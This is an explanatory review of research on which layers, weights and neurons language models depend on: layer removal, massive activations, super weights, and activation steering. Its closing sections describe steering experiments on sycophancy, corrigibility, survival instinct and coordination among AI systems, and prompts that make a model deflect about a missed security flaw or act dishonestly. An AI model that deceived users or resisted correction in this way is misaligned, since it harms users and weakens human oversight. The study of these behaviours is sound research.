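Basu and colleagues expected that removing layers whose ratio is close to 1 would do the least damage, because these layers neither amplify nor dampen relative errors. They tested this by removing single layers from Llama 2 7B, which has a perplexity of 5.47 when intact. For 21 of the 31 layers they could test, removal raised perplexity by less than 0.5. Removing layer 12, which has a ratio of 1.04, raised it least, by 0.22. Removing layer 0 or layer 1 severely damaged the model.

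The ratio only loosely predicts how much damage removing a layer does. Layer 0 stands out with a ratio of 9.41, but layer 1 has a ratio of only 1.13, even though removing it does severe damage. Across all tested layers, the rank correlation between the damage and the ratio's distance from 1 was 0.46. In Mistral 7B it was 0.12, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The length of the vector that a layer adds, divided by the length of the stream it receives, is a simpler measure and predicted the damage better in that model, with a correlation of 0.48.

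Size may also explain why layer 0 is special. Layer 0 of GPT-2 Small makes the stream 11 times as long, so the vector it adds is at least ten times as long as the one it receives. Skipping the layer removes that added vector and leaves the later layers with an input unlike any they received in training.

Damage to a small part of an early layer can be enough to make a model collapse. When Basu and colleagues heavily compressed one of the 468 matrices in GPT-2 Small, located in the layer 0 MLP, perplexity rose from 23 to about 460,000. Compressing the matching matrix in any layer from 3 onwards in the same way raised perplexity by less than 4. They note that their crude compression method exaggerates the absolute numbers. In some models, losing a single weight, called a super weight, reportedly causes collapse.

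### How the test changes the answer

Most of these results come from perplexity or from questions with a few given answers. Song and colleagues' experiment on MMLU has already shown that this choice matters, because the middle and deep layers seemed unimportant until the model had to generate its answer. Song and colleagues also removed layers while testing other abilities, and Shrestha and colleagues ran similar tests on three models:

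| Test | How it is scored | Model | Where removing one layer hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a value by its key (Song and colleagues) | Likelihood | Llama 3.1 8B | First few layers, by up to 80 points |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation (Song and colleagues) | Likelihood | Llama 3.1 8B | Early layers, by up to 30 points |
| MathQA, multiple-choice mathematics (Song and colleagues) | Likelihood | Llama 3.1 8B | Early and middle layers, by up to 6 points |
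| Simple arithmetic (Shrestha and colleagues) | First token of the answer | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Layers near the middle |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (Song and colleagues) | Generation | Qwen3-8B | Several layers, including 6, 23 and 35, by more than 50 points at worst |
| XSUM, summarizing news (Shrestha and colleagues) | Generation | Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B | Only layers whose removal spoils text in general |

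The deeper layers might matter for mathematics rather than for generation. Likelihood tests appear to depend on early layers and generation tests on later ones, but these tests differ in task as well as scoring. GSM8K requires several steps of calculation, while looking up a value requires none.

The damage from removing a layer depends on what the model has to compute as well as on how researchers score it. Shrestha and colleagues gave the model 200 arithmetic problems such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked only whether the first token of the right answer was the most probable one. The model did not have to generate anything, yet removing layers near the middle of Llama still caused large losses in accuracy. XSUM requires a whole summary, but most layers can be removed one at a time with little harm to performance.

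Reasoning also depends on shallow and middle layers. In Qwen3-8B, the three layers in the table lie at relative depths of 0.17, 0.66 and 1. In Llama 3.1 8B, Song and colleagues found the largest drops on GSM8K, of 60 points or more, in the shallow and middle layers. A layer's importance can also come from a small part of it. Each attention sublayer consists of many heads, which compute separate weighted averages, and removing certain single heads from the last layer of Qwen3-8B lowered its GSM8K score by about 60 points.

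Relevant evidence in the prompt can also make up for some of the damage. Song and colleagues found that removing a layer from Llama 3.1 8B did less harm on a set of science questions when they supplied such evidence with each question. The benefit was largest for the middle and deeper layers.

Removing layer 0 is the one deletion that hurts nearly everything the model does, and Shrestha and colleagues mostly left it out of their comparisons because the results were so poor. For other layers, position is a weaker guide to how broad the damage is. Qwen2.5 7B could lose some early layers with little effect, but without layer 2 it repeated itself and its task scores fell sharply. Many of the sharp drops from removing deeper layers are limited to specific abilities. Without layer 23, for example, the same model often failed to close its parentheses when writing code, although its text generally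 stayed fluent.

The best layers to remove can depend on whether damage is measured by perplexity or average accuracy, even though both are broad measures. Basu and colleagues compared two ways of choosing four layers to remove from Llama 2 7B. Removing layers 10, 12, 13 and 30, chosen by the relative error ratio, gave a perplexity of 8.63 and an average accuracy of 65.1% on four multiple-choice tests. Removing layers 24, 26, 27 and 28, which change the direction of the residual stream least, gave a slightly worse perplexity of 8.77 but a better accuracy of 68.2%. Each test had only 300 questions, so the difference in accuracy is suggestive at most.

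Far larger losses can leave perplexity almost unchanged. In *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026) used singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into separate directions and gives each a strength. In trained models, a few directions are much stronger than the rest, and these form the upper spectral tail. The researchers deleted the strongest 1% of directions from the attention and MLP matrices in layers 16 to 24 of Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 32.4 points, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by only 0.22. A comparable change in random directions lowered GSM8K accuracy by 2.6 points, so the size of the edit does not explain the loss.

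This makes the earlier results less reassuring. A model that still predicts ordinary text well without a given layer may have lost much of its ability to do arithmetic, and neither the Pythia experiment nor the count of 21 removable layers in Llama 2 7B could have shown that loss.

### Damage from several layers does not add up

Shihab and colleagues also edited the same nine layers one at a time. The figures below are percentage points lost on GSM8K, from a starting score of 57.8:

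| Edited layer | Points lost |
|---|---|
| 16 | 8.3 |
| 17 | 4.9 |
| 18 | 14.7 |
| 19 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 21.2 |
| 21 | 7.6 |
| 22 | 18.9 |
| 23 | 5.7 |
| 24 | 11.4 |
| All nine together | 34.3 |

The nine separate drops sum to 99.5 points, almost three times the joint drop of 34.3. The joint drop could not have matched that sum, because the model scored only 57.8 before editing and can fail each question only once. A fairer comparison assumes that each edit spoils its own share of the questions independently of the other edits, which would have lowered the score to about 8. The actual score after the joint edit was 23.5, so the edits' effects overlap more than chance would produce. The researchers take this as a sign of partial redundancy between the layers.

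The drop is also larger at each even-numbered layer than at its odd-numbered neighbours, and the drop at layer 20 is almost three times the drop at layer 21. The paper does not explain this pattern, which may be specific to this model or this kind of edit. Still, testing only every second layer and estimating the values in between could mislead.

Removing several whole layers together can instead do more damage than their separate results suggest. In Llama 2 7B, Basu and colleagues found 21 layers whose individual removal raised perplexity by less than 0.5. If these increases added up, removing eight such layers would raise perplexity from 5.47 to less than 9.5. Even if each removal multiplied perplexity by 5.97/5.47, the ratio for a 0.5 increase on the original model, the result would be about 11. Removing the best set of eight layers they report raised perplexity to 11.6.

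Redundancy between layers could explain both findings. If several layers can do similar work, the others can compensate when one is removed, so single ablations make all of them look dispensable. The damage appears only when the backups are removed too. But the spectral edits left each layer with most of its directions, and the separate edits seem to have caused errors on many of the same questions. The two experiments also used different measures and models, so comparing them cannot settle the cause. Whatever the cause, single-layer results do not predict the effect of editing several layers at once.

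### Why an indispensable layer may tolerate small edits

Ablation shows the effect of removing everything a layer adds. A small edit leaves most of that in place, and the model may still perform well after one, even at layer 0.

Some of the harm from an ablation may come from losing the layer's average output rather than its response to a particular text. Belrose and colleagues point out that a network may learn to rely on the average of what its layers add, as a constant offset. An experimenter could separate the two effects by replacing the layer's output with its average, but the ablation studies described here removed the output entirely.

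Models that all need their first layer can differ greatly in how much damage to it they withstand. Shrestha and colleagues generally excluded layer 0 in the models they tested, including an instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, because removing it gave such poor results. Yet when Basu and colleagues set half of the weights in any single layer of Mistral 7B to zero, perplexity rose by at most 0.07. They also looked for the largest share of layer 0's weights that they could remove before perplexity rose by 100, a very loose limit. The share was 50% in GPT-2 Small, 80% in Qwen3-8B and 95% in Mistral 7B.

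TabPFNv2, a transformer that works on tables of data instead of language, shows the same gap. *TACTICL* (2026) reports exact Shapley values for the model's layers, computed by testing every possible combination of them. Layer 0 was the most important layer to keep in the deletion tests, but it was among the safest to replace with a substitute. The last layer was the riskiest to replace.

Steering a layer can do harm even if the model could do without that layer. In Llama 2 7B, removing layer 12, at a relative depth of 0.39, did the least damage. In Raj's steering experiments on four models, the side effects were largest at a relative depth of 0.42.

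## Single weights and extreme activations in the early layers

Removing an early layer can ruin a model because of a handful of numbers that the layer computes. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* calls these numbers massive activations and defines them as values above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. For a short text, Llama 2 7B produces about 40,000 residual-stream values after each layer, and at most four are massive activations. Setting those four to zero where they first appear lowered average accuracy on five standard tests from 69.0% to 36.8% and made perplexity too large to compute. Setting the same number of ordinary values to zero did no harm.

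Replacing the massive activations with their averages over other texts also left accuracy unchanged, at 68.9%. The model depends on these values being present, but they carry almost no information about the text to later layers and act like a constant added to every input.

### How an early MLP creates a massive activation

The two largest activations by magnitude in Llama 2 7B average about 2,557 and −1,507, while the median magnitude is about 0.2. They always occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, out of 4,096, and only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

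The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so each attention sublayer can only apply a fixed linear map to it, whatever text follows. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that in seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations in first position but rarely did so later in the text. According to the paper, the early attention sublayers turn the first token's vector towards a direction that triggers an extremely strong response in one early MLP.

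The MLP in these models has a gate:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W^{\mathrm{down}}\left(\mathrm{SiLU}(W^{\mathrm{gate}}h)\odot W^{\mathrm{up}}h\right)$$

Here $h$ is the normalized input, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$, which is close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive. In that range, each hidden value is roughly a product of two linear functions of $h$, so the output grows with the square of the input. Sun and colleagues found that a single direction $s$ dominates this square in the affected coordinates:

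$$\mathrm{MLP}(h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s^\top h)^2$$

Only a few coordinates $k$ have a very large factor $\lambda_k$, so only those few spike. They share nearly the same direction $s$, so they spike together in nearly fixed proportions.

The residual stream then carries the values forward. Later layers typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to those coordinates, until one or more sublayers near the output add values of about the same size and opposite sign. Converted to layers counted from 0, the positions that Sun and colleagues report are:

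| Model | MLP that writes the massive activation | Relative depth | Sublayers that cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 0.03 | MLP 30 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3 | 0.08 | MLP 38, attention 39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3 and 4 | 0.11 and 0.15 | MLP 26, attention 27 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4 | 0.09 | MLPs 44, 45 and 46, attention 47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6 | 0.17 | MLPs 34 and 35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6 | 0.15 | attention 39 |

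*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* places the start in Llama 2 7B at layer 2, apparently because it counts layers from 1.

### From massive activation to attention sink

The first token's vector in Llama 2 7B has two very large entries, 2,557 and −1,507, which give it a length of about 2,970. Ignoring the learned scaling, the normalization before each later sublayer reduces this length to 64, the square root of the number of entries (4,096). The two large entries become about 55 and −32, and an ordinary entry of 0.2 becomes about 0.004. Later layers therefore receive almost the same vector for the first token, whatever that token is.

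This matters for attention because each head compares a query vector $q_i$, computed at the current token, with a key vector $k_j$ from every token it can see. For keys with $d$ entries, the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i^\top k_m/\sqrt{d})}.$$

A head's attention weights always sum to 1, so the head must always attend to some token. A nearly constant key at the first token gives the head a place to put surplus attention, and many heads learn queries that match this key by default. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

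Suppose the first token has an attention score (the number inside the exponential) of 10, and each of 1,000 other tokens has a score of 0. Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, the first token receives 96% of the attention. The head then adds very little to the stream, because the value vector at a sink (the information that attention would pass on) is close to zero. If the massive activation disappears and the first token's score drops to 0, each token receives about 0.1% of the attention, and the head instead adds an average of the value vectors across the whole text. Many heads in most later layers would do this at once, on any topic, so the damage would be broad.

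Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, directly tested the link between massive activations and attention sinks by removing only an early MLP's output at the first token. In Llama 3 8B, they did this at layer 0. Normally, 85–100% of the heads in the affected layers give the first token at least 30% of their attention on average. After the removal, no head at any depth did so, and the first token's vector was at most about twice as long as the others.

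### What researchers dispute

Researchers agree that early MLPs write the massive activations in Llama and Qwen models, but disagree on what triggers them. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the assumption that SiLU leaves its input nearly unchanged held approximately in only one of six models. They trace the trigger to a single coordinate of the MLP's input. In Llama 3.2 1B this is coordinate 894, which was 8.8 at the first token of one example, while every other coordinate was below 2.

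To test this, they fed the MLP random vectors and moved the largest entry to different coordinates. Moving it to coordinate 894 produced massive activations in the output, while moving it to coordinate 0 or 1742 produced none. In their explanation, the output also grows with the square of the input, and a single coordinate is also a direction, so they disagree with Sun and colleagues only about how the gate behaves and whether the trigger is one coordinate or a mixture of many.

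Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, put more emphasis on the normalization step before the MLP. They call the layer where the extreme activations first appear the Massive Emergence Layer and study it mainly in Qwen3-4B, where they number it layer 7. The learned scaling in that layer's normalization enlarges the first token much more than the others, and the MLP then amplifies the result. Attention sinks begin in the next layer.

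Not every model has a single emergence layer. Qwen2.5 7B has two in the table above. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also found several stages in Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M, where removing one stage only partly reduced the effects. Extreme activations may also arise differently in different tokens. Sun and colleagues argue that full stops and line breaks attend mainly to themselves in early layers and so behave like a first token, but *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) reports different computational pathways for first and later tokens.

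A larger dispute is whether attention sinks need massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different kinds of normalization. In the standard design, the largest activation was 3,818 and 46% of heads counted as sinks by their measure. Another version also normalized each sublayer's output and the queries and keys. Its largest activation was only 92, but 42% of its heads still counted as sinks and it predicted text equally well. A model can therefore learn to form sinks without massive activations. Removing them from a finished model is still unsafe, because its later layers have learned to depend on them.

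Massive activations may also have uses beyond attention. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, found them in image classifiers without attention sublayers. They argue that the large values keep a network's internal vectors away from points where its nonlinear functions switch, so small changes to the input have less effect. In Pythia 160M, setting the six largest activations to zero lowered accuracy from 41% to 21% and made predictions easier to change with small, deliberately chosen disturbances. Zeroing six random activations left accuracy at about 41%. If this explanation holds for large models, losing a massive activation could also make a model less able to tolerate other errors.

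### Super weights

In 2024, researchers at Apple found that a single weight could cause the same kind of collapse. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one weight to zero in the layer 2 MLP of the original Llama 7B. For comparison, they kept that weight and set the 7,000 largest other weights to zero:

| Llama 7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
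|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| One super weight set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 |

Their method for finding super weights needs one prompt and one pass through the model. The down-projection computes each output value as a sum of products:

$$Y_{ij} = \sum_k X_{ik}\,W_{jk}$$

Here $X_{ik}$ is hidden value $k$ at token $i$, and $Y_{ij}$ is output coordinate $j$ at the same token. If one hidden value $X_{ik}$ and one weight $W_{jk}$ are both extremely large, their product dominates the sum, so $Y_{ij} \approx X_{ik}W_{jk}$. The researchers look for a layer where both the input and the output of the down-projection contain a spike. The input spike's position gives $k$ and the output spike's position gives $j$, which together identify the weight. They set that weight to zero and repeat the search until the largest activations have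 shrunk.

The results match the separate work on massive activations. The super weight of Llama 2 7B is in layer 1 and writes to coordinate 2533, one of the two coordinates where that model has massive activations. In the original Llama 7B, removing the super weight shrank the massive activation by 75%.

Most of the super weights that Yu and colleagues list are in layers 1 to 4, but Llama 30B has one in layer 10 and OLMo 7B has one in layer 24 of 32. The list therefore doesn't fully support their statement that super weights always occur in an early layer. Each model they list has between one and six super weights. Instruction tuning did not move the super weights in the models they checked.

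Losing the massive activation explains only part of the damage from removing the super weight. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the activation, they recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. That figure may be too high, because two of the seven scores after the repair match the intact model's to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. The other five tests give about 31%. The super weight acts at every token, so removing it may also do harm at tokens other than the first.

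The collapse also changes which words the model predicts. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. Across 500 prompts, "the" became about twice as probable and the comma about ten times as probable. This shift towards common words and punctuation affects every task that requires the model to generate text.

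### Critical neurons

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of neurons whose loss would cripple a model. A neuron here means a single activation value. They tested 21 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they added random noise to the input vectors 100 times and ranked the neurons by how much their values changed. They then set neurons to zero, starting from the top of the list, until perplexity rose at least tenfold.

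Zeroing three to nine neurons was usually enough to severely damage a model, although it took 23 and 28 in two distilled DeepSeek models. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, zeroing five raised perplexity from 11 to about 1.5 million. The critical neurons were concentrated in the down-projections of the models' outer layers.

The damage often came suddenly as more critical neurons were removed. When asked for the capital of France, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 with one critical neuron removed, 0.46 with two removed, and 0.000005 with three removed. Testing neurons one at a time would have missed this collapse, just as removing layers one at a time can miss the damage from removing several together.

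The counts are upper limits, because the method removes neurons in ranked order without checking whether every removal was necessary. Noise tends to shift large values more than small ones, so the ranking may favour massive activations. Qin and colleagues say they ruled out unusual size as the explanation. Still, both their results and the super-weight results point to the down-projections, where massive activations arise.

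### Models that survive the same damage

Not every model depends on its massive activations. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, set them to zero in a wide range of models, at the point where they first appear:

| Model | Perplexity on Wikipedia text, intact | With massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 4.99 | 26 million |
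| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| OLMo 7B | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| OPT 6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in OLMo 2 7B. Models from the same family can differ greatly, as the two Gemma 3 models do. They found no reliable way to predict which models would collapse. The damage tended to be worse in models whose activation values rose sharply in the first few layers, stayed level and fell sharply at the end, but there were exceptions. A large activation is therefore a reason to test a model, but its size alone does not show that the model depends on it.

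In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) question whether super weights exist in all models. They removed super weights from five models at the coordinates given by Yu and colleagues. This greatly increased perplexity in all five, but did not always cause a comparable drop in accuracy. OLMo 7B's perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, while its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a four-option science test, fell from 73.3% to 60.5%.

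In five other models, removing two weights had no effect. This is weak evidence that those models lack super weights, because Subramanian and colleagues chose the weights by size instead of looking for activation spikes. Yu and colleagues had already shown that removing thousands of larger weights can be harmless. Two of the five models were Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, which both collapsed when Owen and colleagues zeroed their massive activations, so the search by size probably missed the weights that matter.

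Subramanian and colleagues trained only the largest weights in OLMo 1B, between 100 and 8,192 of them, and froze the rest. Accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 60.7% to about 25%, the level of guessing. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the down-projections, accuracy rose to 64.2%, though they ran this comparison only once. Nearly all of the large weights they trained were not super weights, since Yu and colleagues list only two for this model. Even so, the contrast shows that training the same number of weights can improve a model or reduce it to guessing, depending on which weights are trained.

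*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts, the alternative MLPs in a mixture-of-experts model, play a pivotal role in open models of this kind. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, searched four such models for single critical weights. All four had activation spikes and candidate super weights, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text when Wesel removed the candidate weights. Its super weights were in one expert in each of layers 1, 2 and 3, the same experts that the earlier paper had identified.

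Wesel suggests that most of these models are sturdier because their training spreads work across experts, while Qwen3 balances the work over larger batches, which allows more specialization. Wesel did not test this explanation. The method also could not trace some remaining spikes to a particular weight, so it may have missed fragile points in the three sturdier models. Multiple-choice scores again failed to reflect much of the damage, since Qwen3-MoE still scored above chance on MMLU without its super weights.

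### Why one early change can break everything

Massive activations may explain some puzzling results from layer removal. Basu and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B needs layer 1, even though that layer barely amplifies relative errors. Layer 1 contains the model's super weight and writes its massive activations, so skipping it removes both. In Llama 3 8B, the MLP in layer 0 is a cornerstone sublayer, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues eliminated the attention sinks by removing that MLP's output at the first token.

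Qwen3-8B shows a similar overlap. When Song and colleagues removed its layers one at a time, the largest losses in school mathematics came from several layers, including 6, 23 and 35. Layer 6 writes the massive activation, and layer 35 is one of two that cancel it. Layer 23 does neither, so its effect needs another explanation. The matches for layers 6 and 35 are suggestive, but skipping a layer also removes everything else it does. A cleaner test would skip the layer that writes the massive activation and insert the activation's average value by hand. If most abilities returned, losing the activation would have caused most of the damage.

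An independent researcher ran a similar test on OLMo 1B. Setting one super weight in layer 1 to zero raised perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text from 17.4 to 2,884. The researcher then froze the model and trained only a correction to the matrix row containing that weight, which affects just one output coordinate. After 400 training steps, perplexity was down to 25.2. The correction changed many entries in the row rather than just restoring the lost weight, and keeping only the 16 largest changes made the model much worse. So the model did not need that particular weight, as long as other weights could produce a suitable value at the same coordinate.

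Massive activations cannot explain why every fragile early layer is fragile. Owen and colleagues found that GPT-2 barely changed when they set its massive activations to zero. Yet Basu and colleagues made GPT-2 Small collapse by heavily compressing one matrix in the layer 0 MLP, so layer 0 must supply something else that later layers depend on.

In models that do depend on massive activations, the size of an edit predicts its effect poorly. Basu and colleagues could set half of the weights in any single layer of Mistral 7B to zero with almost no loss. Subramanian and colleagues set one weight to zero in layer 1 of the same model, and perplexity became too large to compute. The larger edit presumably left that weight in place. Edits to the same layer can therefore do little or severe damage, depending on whether they disturb a few coordinates at the first token. This is also a reason to look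 closely at factual edits whose subject comes first in the text.

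## Where adding or removing a direction harms unrelated abilities

Steering and directional ablation change the residual stream along one direction while the model runs, without changing any weights. They cannot delete a super weight or stop a layer from working, so any harm must come from the altered stream that later layers receive. They can also leave the massive activation at the first token unchanged, as in Raj's experiments, where steering begins only where the model starts its answer.

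Damage from adding or removing a direction is harder to locate than damage from removing a layer, because it involves choosing a direction and a strength as well as a layer. Most studies choose the layer where the intervention changes the target behaviour most, then measure harm only at that layer.

### How contrasting examples become a vector

Raj steered four models on seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, a preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems. Each vector came from between 204 and 900 questions. With $x^+_{i,\ell}$ for the residual stream at the answer to question $i$ that shows the behaviour, and $x^-_{i,\ell}$ for the stream at the opposite answer, the vector for layer $\ell$ is

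$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(x^+_{i,\ell} - x^-_{i,\ell}\right).$$

Whatever the two cases share, such as the topic, largely cancels, but the vector retains the average difference between the answers, including any difference that happens to accompany the behaviour. If the honest answers in the examples are also shorter, the vector partly encodes brevity, and steering with it may shorten answers no matter which layer the operator picks.

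Herbster and colleagues built their vectors from whole responses. In a typical training scenario, the model has missed a security flaw in a code review, the affected user asks about it, and the system prompt tells the model either to report truthfully or to deflect. The researchers averaged the residual stream over each response and trained a linear classifier to separate the two kinds of response. In three of four cases, the classifier's direction nearly matched the difference between the two kinds' averages, with a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.94. For honesty in Qwen3.6-27B, the similarity was only 0.80.

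The same examples give a vector of different length at each layer. Raj rescales the seven vectors at each layer to their average length, so a coefficient of 1 adds a vector of that length. The length of the residual stream also varies with depth, so the same coefficient can add a vector that is much larger relative to the stream at one layer than at another.

Directional ablation has no coefficient, so the size of the change at each token equals the size of the activation's component along the direction. An experiment that ablates a concept at each layer in turn therefore compares changes of different relative size.

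### Target effect, damage and the ratio between them

A study of depth can look for the layer where the target moves most, the layer where unrelated abilities suffer most, or the layer with the most target effect per unit of damage. In an invented model, steered at one fixed strength, all three differ:

| Layer | Gain in target behaviour | Loss in unrelated abilities | Gain divided by loss |
|---|---|---|---|
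| 6 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 13 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 2.5 |
| 24 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 4.0 |

A researcher who reports that steering works best at layer 13 has measured only the gain in the target behavior, not whether steering there harms unrelated abilities.

The ratio of gain to loss can also be misleading, because it can be high where a vector has almost no effect. A layer with a gain of 0.01 and a loss of 0.001 has a ratio of 10, but the gain is too small to be useful, and at a higher strength the loss may grow faster than the gain. For an operator who needs a certain target effect, it is more useful to compare the loss from steering at each layer with just enough strength to produce that effect.

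### Steering under a limit on losses

In November 2026 Raj made the trade-off explicit with a rule to maximize the target effect without losing more than a set amount on three multiple-choice benchmarks. The target effect is scored as the probability that the model gives to the answer showing the behaviour when it can choose between only two answers.

Raj chose the layer first, without using benchmark scores. He steered every layer with coefficients of 1 and −1 and found the layer where the two target scores differed most. He then tried nine coefficients from −2 to 2 at the nine layers around that point, and kept the layer with the largest combined gain in the two directions.

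| Model | Number of layers | Chosen layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 32 | 11–13 | 0.35–0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32 | 12–16 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 32 | 13–15 | 0.42–0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 28 | 17–19 | 0.63–0.70 |

Because the search compared layers at equal coefficients, part of a layer's advantage may come from having a longer vector relative to the stream.

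With the layer fixed, the benchmarks MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag limited the strength. Let $L_k(\alpha)$ be the lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy on benchmark $k$. A coefficient is allowed under a loss budget $\varepsilon$ if

$$\min_k L_k(\alpha) \ge -\varepsilon.$$

Among the allowed coefficients, Raj took the one with the largest target effect. The best effect available at each budget forms what he calls the behaviour–capability frontier. If no useful coefficient passed, the model stayed unsteered. He then froze each setting and tested it on new questions, where it survived only if the target still moved reliably and all three benchmarks still met the budget. Four models, seven behaviours and two directions give 56 combinations for each budget:

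| Loss budget | Combinations with any steering | Survived on new questions | Survival rate | Share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 steered combinations kept their target effect, but only nine kept their benchmark scores. At the 3-point budget, 48 of the 55 kept their target effect and 44 kept their benchmark scores. The average target effect was 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on new ones. So the target effect carried over well, but the absence of damage was less reliable.

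Some of these failures occur because the test allows for sampling error. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 6% of 1,500 questions, with as many gains as losses. The net loss is zero, but the lower end of a 95% confidence interval is about 1.2 points below zero, so the setting fails a budget that allows a 1-point loss. Raj acknowledges that this uncertainty may partly explain why few settings survive at this budget. Selection also contributes, because the search favours coefficients that looked harmless on one sample of questions, sometimes by luck.

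Results also differed by model. None of Llama 2's three steered combinations passed the benchmark test at 1 point, while four of Mistral's five passed in full. At 3 points, Mistral did worst, with eight of 14 passing, and Qwen2.5 did best, with 12 of 14.

### Losses outside the protected tests

At the settings chosen under the 3-point budget, Raj found an average loss of about 10 points on GSM8K and a rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text. Neither test had been used to limit the strength. Both losses tended to grow with relative perturbation strength, with rank correlations across the 56 settings of 0.82 for text prediction and 0.57 for mathematics. Both correlations were positive within every model. The chosen layers within each model lie close together, so these correlations provide little evidence about the effect of depth.

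The intended effect could also disappear in free text. A judge model graded answers from 0 to 4 for how strongly they showed the behaviour. For sycophancy, the average was 1.35 when Raj steered against it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when he steered towards it. For hallucination, it was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 in both directions, so steering against hallucination appears to have made the model hallucinate slightly more. Raj did not check the judge against human raters. Even so, a large gain on two-option questions doesn't guarantee that steering at that layer will control the behaviour in free text.

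Raj made only one comparison across depth, and it did not include these abilities. It found that shifts in other behaviours peaked at a relative depth of 0.42, which is layer 13 in the three 32-layer models. Layer 13 is also the chosen layer for 15 of the 21 model-behaviour pairs involving those models. For these abilities, the study measured a trade-off only at selected layers, so it does not show how damage varies with depth.

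### What random directions can test

For each of the 109 distinct settings on the frontier, Raj also steered with 20 random vectors of the same length as the real one, and with 20 vectors built from the same examples after randomly swapping which answer counted as showing the behaviour. A third set contained random vectors scaled to change next-token predictions on unrelated prompts about as much as the real vector did, measured by KL divergence. The real vectors moved the target by 0.124 on average, while all three kinds of control barely moved it.

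The target effect therefore depends on the direction. These controls don't show whether the harm does too, because Raj used them to test the target effect, not to measure lost abilities. But in the third set, Raj could scale a random vector to match the real one's disturbance of unrelated predictions in 94.7% of attempts, so a direction without any meaning can also disturb unrelated text. The random vector may have to be longer, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that models absorb changes along random directions more than changes along concept directions.

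To test whether certain layers are fragile whatever direction is added, one could steer every layer with random vectors of equal relative strength and test several abilities each time. If random and meaningful vectors both did most of their damage at the same layers, that would suggest the layers themselves are fragile. Damage only from meaningful vectors would suggest that the cause is what the model represents at those layers.

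### Coherence from layer to layer

Herbster and colleagues come closer to a profile of damage by layer. Their sweep covers Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the 64 layers of Qwen3.6-27B, and a judge model scored both coherence and the target trait. They used a system prompt that instructed the model to be dishonest or dismissive, and tested whether steering could restore honesty or compassion.

In Llama, honesty recovered best around layer 26 and compassion around layer 29, at relative depths of 0.33 and 0.37. In Qwen, both peaked near layer 32, at 0.51. The earliest and latest layers responded poorly. Adding a large fixed vector for compassion to Llama severely reduced coherence beyond layer 30, just past the layer where steering worked best.

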